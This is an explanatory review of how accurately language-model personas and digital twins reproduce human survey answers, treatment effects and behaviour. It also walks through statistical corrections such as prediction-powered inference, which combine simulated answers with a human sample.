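More information about the person might help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a digital twin as a language model combined with rich information about one person to mimic that person's behaviour. The most favourable result comes from Park and colleagues, who built agents for 1,052 Americans. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, agents based on interviews reproduced people's survey answers almost as consistently as the people themselves did when asked again, and agents based only on demographic attributes did worse.

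The rate at which people repeat their own answers is a sensible ceiling for a model's accuracy, since a model can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. But scoring a model against that ceiling can make a weak prediction look strong. If people repeat their answer 80% of the time and 70% of them say "yes", a model that always answers "yes" already reaches about 88% of the ceiling (70 divided by 80). The interview agents' lead over the demographic agents is more informative than their closeness to the ceiling, because both faced the same questions.

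Later evidence is less encouraging. Gupta's Science News article *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) reports on a study which found that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they are modelled on. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes attempts to improve such twins with voter-file data, information on attitudes, step-by-step reasoning and a better language model. None of these reliably improved accuracy across questions, and one configuration that helped on other questions made the estimate of President Trump's job approval worse. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but it offers a reasonable explanation that a regression learns from data how strongly each fact relates to the answer, while a prompted model has to guess.

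### Group shares and the differences between groups

Errors about individuals can cancel in a group average, so a model can estimate the share of "yes" answers more accurately than it predicts single answers. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) summarises Verasight's first test, in which simulated samples came within four percentage points of the human result on frequently asked political questions. The error averaged 10 points within subgroups and could reach 30 in the smallest ones. Subgroup errors can also cancel in the total, as when two groups of equal size have errors of +10 and −10 points.

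Part of the subgroup error comes from sampling error in the human data. If half of a 50-person subgroup answers yes, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points. That cannot plausibly explain a 30-point miss, but it makes a subgroup figure from a small survey a poor standard for judging a model.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared digital twins with the kind of survey it runs. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the accompanying chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

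How answers were recorded may have contributed to this. Pew drew one answer per simulated respondent. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that this can turn a common attitude in a group into near-unanimity, and instead scored each model's whole distribution of answers. The invented figures below show how much the recording rule can change the difference between two groups.

| "Yes" in each group | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
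|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Model, average of its probabilities | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Model, likelier answer recorded for each person | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

If the model's probabilities had been 80% and 70%, recording the more likely answer each time would have given 100% in both groups and hidden the difference. Sampling at temperature 1 would avoid this unless the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. An exaggerated gap between groups may therefore come from a stereotype in the model, the recording rule, or both. A researcher can find out by recording the same model's answers both ways.

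*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. It grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. When the models answered in the persona of a group, their estimates were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

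Losing to the survey average may be less serious than it sounds. The average is calculated from the human answers, so its overall level is correct, and it predicts each group very well where groups differ little. Suppose 55% of one group and 65% of another answer "yes". Predicting 60% for both gives an average error of 5 points. A model that predicts 43% and 53% gets the 10-point difference exactly right but misses each group by 12 points. The comparison with the average therefore mixes the second target with the third.

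Ratto also found that the models shrank differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. In reports of access to services, for example, they erased differences that the surveys had found, while on other questions they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so averaging several models will not reliably correct the error.

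*Population Fidelity* (2026) scored accuracy and the structure of group differences separately. Accuracy was often high, but much of it came from staying close to the centre of the survey. Structure was the weakest component in 159 of the combinations tested, and accuracy was the weakest in none. In another 30 combinations, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns of differences was between −0.026 and 0, which means the models had missed the differences rather than reversed them.

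In a study of Denise's job offer, a plausible overall share of yes answers is poor evidence that the simulation accurately reflects how town and city people differ.

### Effects that are right when the levels are wrong

The strongest evidence in favour of simulation concerns treatment effects. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments, in which random groups of people in the United States had seen different texts or questions. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85. *Probable but Not Valid* notes that this is about as good as human forecasters. The match also held for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the training data, so GPT-4 was probably not just recalling results.

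A correlation of 0.85 means the simulated effects account for about 72% of the variation among the real ones. That is valuable to a researcher choosing which of several quite different interventions to test on people first.

A correlation does not change when every effect is multiplied by the same positive number. If three real treatments move answers by 2, 4 and 8 points and the simulation predicts 4, 8 and 16, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is twice the real effect. GPT-4's predicted effects were also too large and had to be scaled down. The size of that adjustment has to come from experiments with known human results, and it may not suit a new topic.

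The 0.85 correlation also depends on how much the effects differ. Across 70 experiments on many subjects, some treatments work well and others hardly at all, so a model can get much of the ordering right by telling the strong treatments from the weak ones. Ranking five similar vaccination messages whose real effects lie between 1 and 3 points is harder, and the correlation between their predicted and real effects could be far lower.

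Effects can be right when levels are wrong because an effect is a difference. If a model overstates people's reluctance by 30 points for both the small raise and the large one, subtracting one share from the other removes the error, as with Model D in the table at the start of the section. A bias towards the word "no" can also cancel, as long as it is equally strong in both conditions.

With yes/no answers, a model's bias cancels only approximately when two conditions are compared, because the bias usually adds a constant to the log-odds rather than to the percentage. Suppose the larger raise adds 0.8 to the log-odds of accepting, for both people and the model. If 60% of people accept at first, acceptance rises to 77%, an effect of 17 points. A model that starts at 30% rises to 49%, an effect of 19 points, which is close to the human one. A model that starts at 95% rises only to 98%, an effect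 of 3 points, even though the raise shifts its log-odds as much as people's.

Even a researcher who cares only about effects therefore cannot ignore levels. A baseline share near 0% or 100% leaves little room for a treatment's effect to show. In the simulation by Khaokaew and colleagues, close to 90% of the answers to the simplest prompt were "yes", so no health message could have raised reporting by more than about ten points. Comparing effects in log-odds reduces the problem if the researcher has token probabilities or enough runs to estimate shares near 0% or 100%.

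Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. This bias is directly relevant to Denise. In one of their three scenarios, a person chooses between a teaching job at a prestigious college on the east coast and one at a less prestigious college on the west coast with a better chance of a permanent contract. Participants read either that they had offers from both colleges, that they already worked at the first, or that they already worked at the second. The jobs are the same in every version, so if more people choose a college when told they already work there, the cause is its description as their current job.

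The 1,100 participants made their choices while talking with a chatbot, after either a simple or a mentally demanding exchange, and showed robust biases. Models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 received each participant's demographic details and conversation transcript. They reproduced the human biases closely, though some did so better than others. This is good evidence about group-level effects in a two-option choice, and it covers models newer than GPT-4.

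This comparison has three limitations. First, the scenarios come from a classic study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser that other researchers replicated in 2021, so the models' training data may have included the expected result. Second, the human results are noisy. Three scenarios, three versions and two kinds of conversation make 18 combinations. If each person took part in only one, each combination had about 61 people, and a difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 9 points. A model could therefore be off by several points without anyone noticing. Third, the choices were hypothetical, and participants did not have to act on them, for example by moving across the country.

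### Social influence in people and in models

Nearly all the human data so far consist of people's statements about what they thought or would do. A model can match those statements and still predict behaviour poorly, because people do not always do what they say.

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, also used stated choices, in this case to measure adoption thresholds. A person's adoption threshold is the share of other people who must adopt something before that person does, and it matters in every simulation where agents react to one another. In one experiment 277 people chose among energy policies, and in another 284 people chose among messaging apps. Each option showed the percentage of peers who supported the policy or friends who used the app, and participants could reject all the options. Five models then made the same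 kind of choices in the personas of these participants.

The researchers did not ask anyone for a threshold. They estimated from the choices how much each feature mattered, and calculated

threshold = (value of staying put − value of the option on its own) / weight of social influence

If staying put scores 1 unit higher than adopting, the person adopts once half of the others have when the weight is 2, and once a quarter have when it is 4.

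All five models had lower thresholds than people in both experiments. Many people were willing to adopt either almost at once or hardly ever, while the models' thresholds clustered near the low end. For the energy policies, the share of peers was the least important of six features to people, with 13.0% of the total weight. Its weight was 51.1% for GPT-3.5, 32.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 29.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24.1% for DeepSeek V3.2.

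A given rise in the percentage of supporters also changed GPT-5 mini's answers more than people's, although the feature's importance of 11.8% makes that model look like an exception. Importance is a share of the total, so it falls when other features also have larger effects.

The models' preferences for the other features of the policies and apps were broadly similar to people's, so a researcher who had tested only those features would have judged the simulation a success. The error about social influence would have grown once the agents interacted. In one set of network simulations, making 20% of the members GPT-3.5 agents and leaving the rest with human thresholds multiplied support for the policies by 1.14 and the number of people who switched apps by 2.22. A simulated population of only such agents would probably overestimate how far a product or an opinion spreads.

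### An epidemic game with human players

*The Epi-LLM Framework* provides a benchmark of human behavior, though only behavior in a game. At the American University of Iraq–Baghdad, participants played an epidemic game on their smartphones, which used Bluetooth to record real contacts between players. Each player could quarantine, which earned 5 points and gave complete protection, or stay active, which earned 10 points in one group and 15 in the other. Players in the second group therefore gave up more points by quarantining. Players who died in the game lost everything.

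The researchers gave simulated players the same choice once a day for 15 days. They took each player's health beliefs from participants' survey answers about how likely infection seemed, how serious it would be, how well quarantine works and how able they felt to keep to it. Four open models (DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Nemotron 120B and GPT-OSS 120B) made the decisions.

Perceived seriousness was the strongest predictor of quarantine. Each additional point on the seriousness scale multiplied the odds of quarantine by about 1.39, which would raise a 30% chance to 37%. The regression's pseudo-R² was 0.055, compared with 0.072 in the human trial, so beliefs explained a small part of the decisions in both.

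This result is favourable but limited. It concerns the third target, which kinds of people say "yes" more often, and leaves the daily share of "yes" untested. Similar fit does not mean similar behaviour, because beliefs could explain 5% of the variation both in a population that quarantines on a fifth of all days and in one that quarantines on most days.

The agents also failed to reproduce the way strong health beliefs changed how much the cost of quarantine mattered to human players. In one regression, the higher cost reduced quarantine by about 42% among agents with weak beliefs, but there was no clear sign that stronger beliefs changed this effect. The researchers suggest that training may push models towards the socially approved answer, or that the models infer that the game's aim is to limit infections. Either would make the agents cautious for reasons the players did not share.

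Each model ran the epidemic only once, so differences between the models are partly due to chance. Llama 3 70B gave nearly the same decisions in ten repeats, while Nemotron's self-agreement was around 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random. The paper suggests that a more variable model may represent human decisions better, but that holds only if the model's answers vary when it simulates people who really are undecided.

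### Votes, and the gap between intention and act

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated survey data with the results of 14 Senate races. The simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large misses. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in a party's share.

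The synthetic data was slightly less accurate than the polls, and with only 14 races, part of the gap could be due to chance. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the polls doing better. The polls' own error of 6.4 may be more instructive, because it shows that asking real people doesn't perfectly predict how voters behave either.

A simulation that copies a survey inherits this error and adds its own. If the two are independent, their squares add up. A simulation that missed the surveys by 5.3 points would then miss the election by 8.3:

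√(6.4² + 5.3²) ≈ 8.3

The same holds for Denise's job offer. A model that perfectly reproduced how people answer a survey question about the offer would still mispredict everyone who says "yes" and then stays at the school. To predict who accepts, a researcher has to check the model's answers against whether people actually took the job.

### Advertising clicks and other rare decisions

Some decisions are nearly always "no". If 1% of the people who see an advertisement click on it, a model that answers "no" for everyone is right 99% of the time but never predicts a click. Click records measure what people do, whereas a persona's answer to "Would you click?" imitates what people say they would do, and people may say "yes" far more often than they click.

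The usual scores help little here. The table shows four constant forecasts for an advertisement with a true click rate of 1%. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is again better.

| Forecast for every viewer | Predicted clicks per 10,000 views | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0100 | infinite |
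| 1% | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 200 | 0.0100 | 0.059 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

When clicks are rare, a forecast of no clicks gets the same Brier score as a forecast of twice the true number, and both score almost as well as the true number. The logarithmic score rules out a forecast of zero, but it also barely separates 1% from 2%, a difference that doubles an advertiser's expected income. A study of rare decisions should therefore report the predicted and actual number of "yes" answers alongside any score.

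Recording one answer per persona also works badly. Under greedy decoding, an advertisement with a 1% click rate and one with a 3% rate both get zero clicks. Sampling can reveal such differences, but only with many answers. To detect a difference between 1.0% and 1.2% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 43,000 independent answers for each advertisement.

Prompt sensitivity is also easy to miss when "yes" is rare. A rewording that adds 0.8 to the log-odds moves a 1% click rate to 2.2%. The measures used for close decisions would count this answer as stable because it changed by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the simulated campaign gets more than twice as many clicks.

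A model can still be useful for choosing between advertisements if the same error affects all of them. If every predicted click rate is ten times too high, the ranking is still correct, and a modest number of real clicks can show how far to scale the rates down. The ranking fails if the error differs between advertisements, for example because the model overrates those that mention how many people have already bought the product. The experiments on adoption thresholds give a reason to expect this overrating.

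## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Researchers can use human answers to correct a simulation's error as well as measure it. If a model answers "yes" too often for 200 people who have also answered the question themselves, it probably does so for 10,000 similar people too, and a researcher can subtract the error measured in the 200 from the result for the 10,000. The alternative is to use simulated answers uncorrected in place of human ones.

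### Why agreement on past studies is not enough

Researchers who use a model instead of people in a new study usually justify it by showing that the model's answers resemble people's in some existing studies. Hullman and colleagues call this "heuristic validation". They argue that it cannot support a confirmatory study, however close the resemblance, because it does not rule out systematic errors on the new question.

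Econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues gives two conditions that together make it valid to substitute a model's answers for people's. One is that the model's training data contain none of the scenarios the researcher wants to generalise to, because otherwise its success on known studies could come partly from memory. This is hard to check because the developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data.

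The other condition is that swapping human answers for simulated ones leaves the averages behind the result unchanged. High accuracy does not ensure this. Suppose 70% of city people and 50% of town people accept a job offer, and a model correctly predicts the answers of 90% of the people in each group. If all its errors in the city are false acceptances and all its errors in the town are false refusals, the simulated shares are 80% and 40%. If the groups are the same size, the overall share is still right, but the gap between them doubles from 20 points to 40. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, which Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

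A researcher can verify the second condition only with human answers to the new question, which would remove the need for a substitute. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend combining a human sample with simulated answers and correcting for the difference between them. Under stated assumptions, this method gives valid estimates even if the model is badly biased.

### Simulations as pilot studies

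Many people who use simulations do not want to replace the final study. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* argues that researchers can already use them for pilot and exploratory work, where errors usually do less harm.

Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, argue that piloting a questionnaire on simulated personas can be useful even if their answers are inaccurate. Their software gives a draft questionnaire to 50 personas and examines the reasoning that the model writes before each answer. If the personas interpret a question in incompatible ways, the question is faulty, even though the personas are simulated. One draft question asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content in the past month. Personas unfamiliar with AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise it, while those familiar with AI answered "often" because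 they thought they would. The question therefore conflated exposure to AI-generated content with the ability to detect it.

Twelve researchers tried the software on their own studies. It often flagged problems that they otherwise found only through human pilots or further interviews. In Denise's prompt, the new job "adds forty minutes to your daily drive", which some personas might read as forty minutes each way. Personas could answer "no" under either reading, so only their reasoning would reveal the ambiguity. But if all 50 personas read the phrase the same way, that is weak evidence that people will too, because one model produced all the personas.

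Choosing which treatments to test on people is riskier, because it does depend on the simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues used simulations to replicate 156 experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people showed none. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate messages really work. A model with both of these rates would select about 8 of them and 75 of the other 90, so a selected message would be no more likely to work than one picked at random. This example is pessimistic, because the two maximums may come from different models and some of the effects that were not significant in people may be real. Ranking messages by predicted effect size may still help.

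### Prediction-powered inference for a share of "yes"

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small human sample with many predictions. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that for an average it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. For a yes/no question it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of people from the target population and ask them the question.
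2. Write a persona for each of these people and have the model answer the same question.
3. Run the same prompt on a much larger set of personas from the same population, for example from census records.
4. Calculate

corrected share = human share + (simulated share in the large set − simulated share for the interviewed people)

Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated people say "yes". Of 200 real people, 52% say "yes", while 68% of their simulated counterparts do. The simulated share is therefore 16 points too high for these 200 people, and subtracting 16 from 70 gives a corrected share of 54%.

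If the 200 people are a random sample, the correction is unbiased for any model, because the difference between the two simulated shares averages zero over repeated samples. Here the difference is 2 points, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people whose simulated answer is "no".

Unbiased does not mean precise. If the simulated and real answers of individuals have a correlation of about 0.3, the 200 people divide roughly like this:

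| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Person says "yes" | 85 | 19 |
| Person says "no" | 51 | 45 |

The model is wrong about 70 of the 200 people, and these errors add noise. Let y be a person's answer and f the simulated one, each coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With n people and N additional personas, the variance of the corrected share is

Var(y − f) / n + Var(f) / N

The differences y − f have a variance of about 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the human answers. The corrected estimate is therefore free of the model's bias but less precise, with a standard error of about 4.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human answers alone.

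A weighted version avoids most of this loss by multiplying the term in brackets in step 4 by a number λ. At λ = 0 the simulation has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the plain version. The value that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

In the example, λ is about 0.32, so the estimate becomes 52 + 0.32 × 2, or about 52.6%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The 10,200 simulated answers improve precision about as much as 20 additional interviews would. The table shows how this depends on the correlation when the shares and sample sizes stay the same.

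| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Standard error, plain version | Standard error, best weight | Value in additional interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 points | 3.4 points | 19 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 3.1 points | 65 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | 185 |

Adding more personas hardly helps. If the correlation between simulated and human answers is 0.3, even an unlimited number of personas would make 200 interviews only about as informative as 220. Averaging several runs for each persona can help more, because random variation between runs lowers the correlation. If the kappa between two runs is 0.7, averaging many runs would raise the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.36, and the gain from the equivalent of 19 extra interviews to 29.

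### Gains on real data

The best weight has to be estimated from the human sample, which introduces more error. Mani and colleagues calculated when the weighted version is still more accurate than human answers alone. For normally distributed data and a very large simulated set, the correlation between simulated and human answers must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for a human sample of 200 and 0.24 for a sample of 20. Yes/no answers are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

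Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the share can also make the result look too certain. The usual formula then gives a narrower confidence interval than human answers alone would, even when the true error is larger. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled cases, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues instead split the sample in half, use each half to estimate the weight for the other, and average the two results.

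Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both versions with 100 human answers on three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They used four small models and four methods of generating answers. The table gives the range across the four methods, averaged over the questions.

| Estimate | Average error, relative to the true value | Change in effective sample size |
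|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | not reported |
| Plain correction | 7% to 19% | −32% to −43% |
| Weighted correction | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

In tests with no yes/no questions, the plain correction combined 100 human answers with simulated ones and was only as accurate as about 57 to 68 human answers alone. The weighted correction was as accurate as 101 to 107 human answers, and 114 in the best single case. It gave the simulated answers low average weights, between 0.05 and 0.3, so most of the accuracy came from the human answers.

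The largest example that Hullman and colleagues cite is closer to a binary decision. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula for a share, that gain implies a correlation of about 0.35, so the 0.3 in the worked example is not too pessimistic.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has enough human answers to estimate the bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. For a simple survey, the answer may often be yes. At the 2023 price of the epidemic simulation, the 10,200 simulated answers would cost about $4. That is cheap for the equivalent of 19 interviews, but a gain of that size rarely changes a conclusion. It matters more when each interview is expensive, as with doctors or company directors. *Using Language Models to Predict Group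 Experiment Results* (2026) makes a similar case for experiments: biased simulated responses may deserve some weight alongside a small human sample if they contain information about the human effect.

Correcting the overall share does not correct the share in every group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet question, the error fell in six of the seven subgroups they list but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. To compare people in cities and towns, a researcher needs a human sample from each. With 100 people in each sample, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, and adding simulated answers that have a correlation of 0.3 with the human answers reduces it only to 6.7.

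### The cost of a poor prompt

Suppose a different prompt wording lowers the simulated share from 70% to 50% in the large set and from 68% to 48% for the interviewed people. A study without human answers would report 50% instead of 70%, but the plain corrected share is 54% with either wording. If a prompt makes the model answer "no" for everyone, the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is the human share of 52%. A poor prompt therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as three conditions hold.

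The prompt, the model version and the decoding rule must be the same for both sets of personas. If a provider updates the model between the two sets, the errors no longer cancel. Running the sets in mixed order guards against this.

The researcher must also choose the prompt before seeing the human answers. In the example, the weighted adjustment varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Someone who tried ten prompts and kept the one with the highest corrected share would raise the estimate by about 1.6 points on average if the ten adjustments were independent. Real prompts produce overlapping errors, so the effect would usually be smaller. A researcher who wants to compare prompts must therefore do so on a separate part of the human sample.

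The human sample must represent the target population. If the 200 people are online volunteers who are unusually willing to change jobs, the correction moves the estimate towards the volunteers' answers. Weighting the volunteers by known characteristics can help. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues that remains valid if either the model of who takes part or the model of the answers is right, but no method can correct the estimate if both are wrong. Even a perfect sample only corrects the simulation towards what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

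### Corrections without human answers to the question

Without a human sample, a researcher can still try to remove a known fault, such as a general preference for the word "no". They can measure the log-odds of "yes" on neutral questions and subtract them from the log-odds for each persona. If the neutral value is −0.8 and Denise's is −0.4, her corrected value is +0.4, and her chance of accepting the job rises from 40% to 60%. The researcher can also correct for this preference by asking the question in both directions and averaging the results.

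These corrections make the model more consistent with itself but add no information about people. If averaging the two directions gives 40% acceptance but 52% of real people would accept, the estimate is still 12 points too low, and the simulated answers alone can't show this. The size of the preference also varies between questions, as it did in Huang's dilemmas, so subtracting a fixed amount will correct some answers too much and others too little.

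Hullman and colleagues say that changing the prompt, answer format or temperature can improve a simulation but gives no basis for valid inference. Such changes can still be useful before a correction with human data if they raise the correlation between simulated and human answers. Subtracting the same number of percentage points from every simulated answer has no effect on the corrected result, because it lowers both simulated shares equally.

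Tuning prompts until a model reproduces known human results uses human data, but the data come from other studies. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, did this with investor profiles for four models. One of their measures was loss aversion, the weight that people give to a loss relative to an equal gain, for which they took 2.25 as the human benchmark. In a simple version of the theory, someone with that value accepts a coin flip that could lose them $100 only if they could win more than $225.

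With a "rational" profile, the models' loss aversion was between 1.12 and 1.90, so they accepted too many gambles. A profile describing an investor who finds losses particularly painful raised loss aversion to 3.00. At that value, a simulated investor refuses a gamble with a possible win of $250 that the benchmark person accepts. Similarly, a profile that values collective wisdom raised the share of decisions that followed the crowd to 90%, compared with 65% to 75% in human experiments.

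Yee and Koh wanted to find the range of values that profiles can produce, and a milder profile might match the benchmark. But a prompt that gives the right loss aversion for gambles could still be wrong about vaccination or a job offer. Tuning to a benchmark is therefore another form of heuristic validation, and checking the tuned prompt on a new question again requires human answers.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on human responses, can carry over better to new experiments. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a study by Kolluri and colleagues in which training two open models on about 2.9 million responses cut their prediction error on unseen experiments by 26% to 30% relative to GPT-4o. The paper treats prompting, fine-tuning and correction as complementary. However, fine-tuning and correction need separate human answers, because a model's errors on its own training data are unusually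 small and researchers cannot use them to estimate its bias elsewhere. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

### The illusion of intervention

When a researcher gives a model the same persona with two versions of a question that differ in a single fact, the model may also change the rest of the person it simulates. A persona specifies only a few characteristics, and the model fills in the others from the whole prompt, including the treatment. So although the effect of a treatment seems easier to simulate than the share of people who answer yes, the difference between the two answers may not come from the treatment alone.

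Suppose a researcher changes the raise in Denise's offer from 10% to 20%. If Denise is short of money, she accepts the smaller raise 70% of the time and the larger one 80% of the time. If she is comfortable, she accepts 40% and 50% of the time. The larger raise adds 10 points in both cases. But if the model treats her as short of money in 30% of replies with the smaller raise and 60% with the larger one, the simulated acceptance rate rises from 49% to 68%. Of that 19-point increase, 9 points come from the change in how often the model treats her as short of money.

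Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a simulated customer would "purchase" or "not purchase" each of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised the price in the prompt, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for what a competing product cost. In a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell as prices rose, but the simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

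Gui and Toubia attribute this to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $6" can mean that a researcher set the price or that the shop happens to charge it. In everyday data, a high price is often a clue that competitors are expensive and the product is good, but a price set at random in an experiment is unrelated to either.

Adding details to the prompt can fix some of these assumptions but creates another problem. When Gui and Toubia stated a competitor's price, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor, and only then. Few real shoppers follow this rule so strictly. As Gui and Toubia added up to 30 personal characteristics, the error first fell and then rose. Ren and colleagues added "no preference" statements, but these did not remove a trait's influence on unrelated choices. In 1,240 cases, a choice shifted clearly both with and without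 such a statement, and in 1,237 of them it shifted in the same direction both times.

Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this. Across several GPT models, this reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt also asked the model to predict the customer's behaviour as an expert instead of answering as the customer, so the disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 53 points to 40, which is still too large for most purposes. Fine-tuning on the human survey reduced it to 13 points for product categories left out of training, and combining both methods reduced it to 11.

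*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for the problem. After the treatment, the researcher asks the simulated person a control question about something the treatment cannot have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated populations differ too. In one experiment, personas with only an age and a sex read one of two leading statements before a political question. Their answers to the control questions differed substantially between the conditions in most of the six models.

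Some of that difference is chance. With 30 runs per condition, as in most of the study, an evenly split yes/no characteristic would differ between conditions by about 10 points on average even if nothing had changed. Some of the control questions also asked about political ideology and party, and a leading statement might change real people's answers to those. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but checking only those can miss a change in something more relevant, such as Denise's finances.

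Lin and colleagues then added characteristics to the persona a few at a time, using the same values in both conditions. General facts such as income and education sometimes made the differences larger. Details closely related to the treatment and the question usually reduced them, though not in every model. Stating Denise's savings and current salary would make more sense than stating her region or marital status.

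Prediction-powered inference can also remove this bias, but it needs human answers in both conditions. The researcher randomly assigns real people to the 10% or the 20% raise, corrects each simulated share using the answers of the people who saw that offer, and subtracts one corrected share from the other. A correction estimated only at the 10% raise would not be enough, because the model may make different assumptions about Denise when the offer is 20%.
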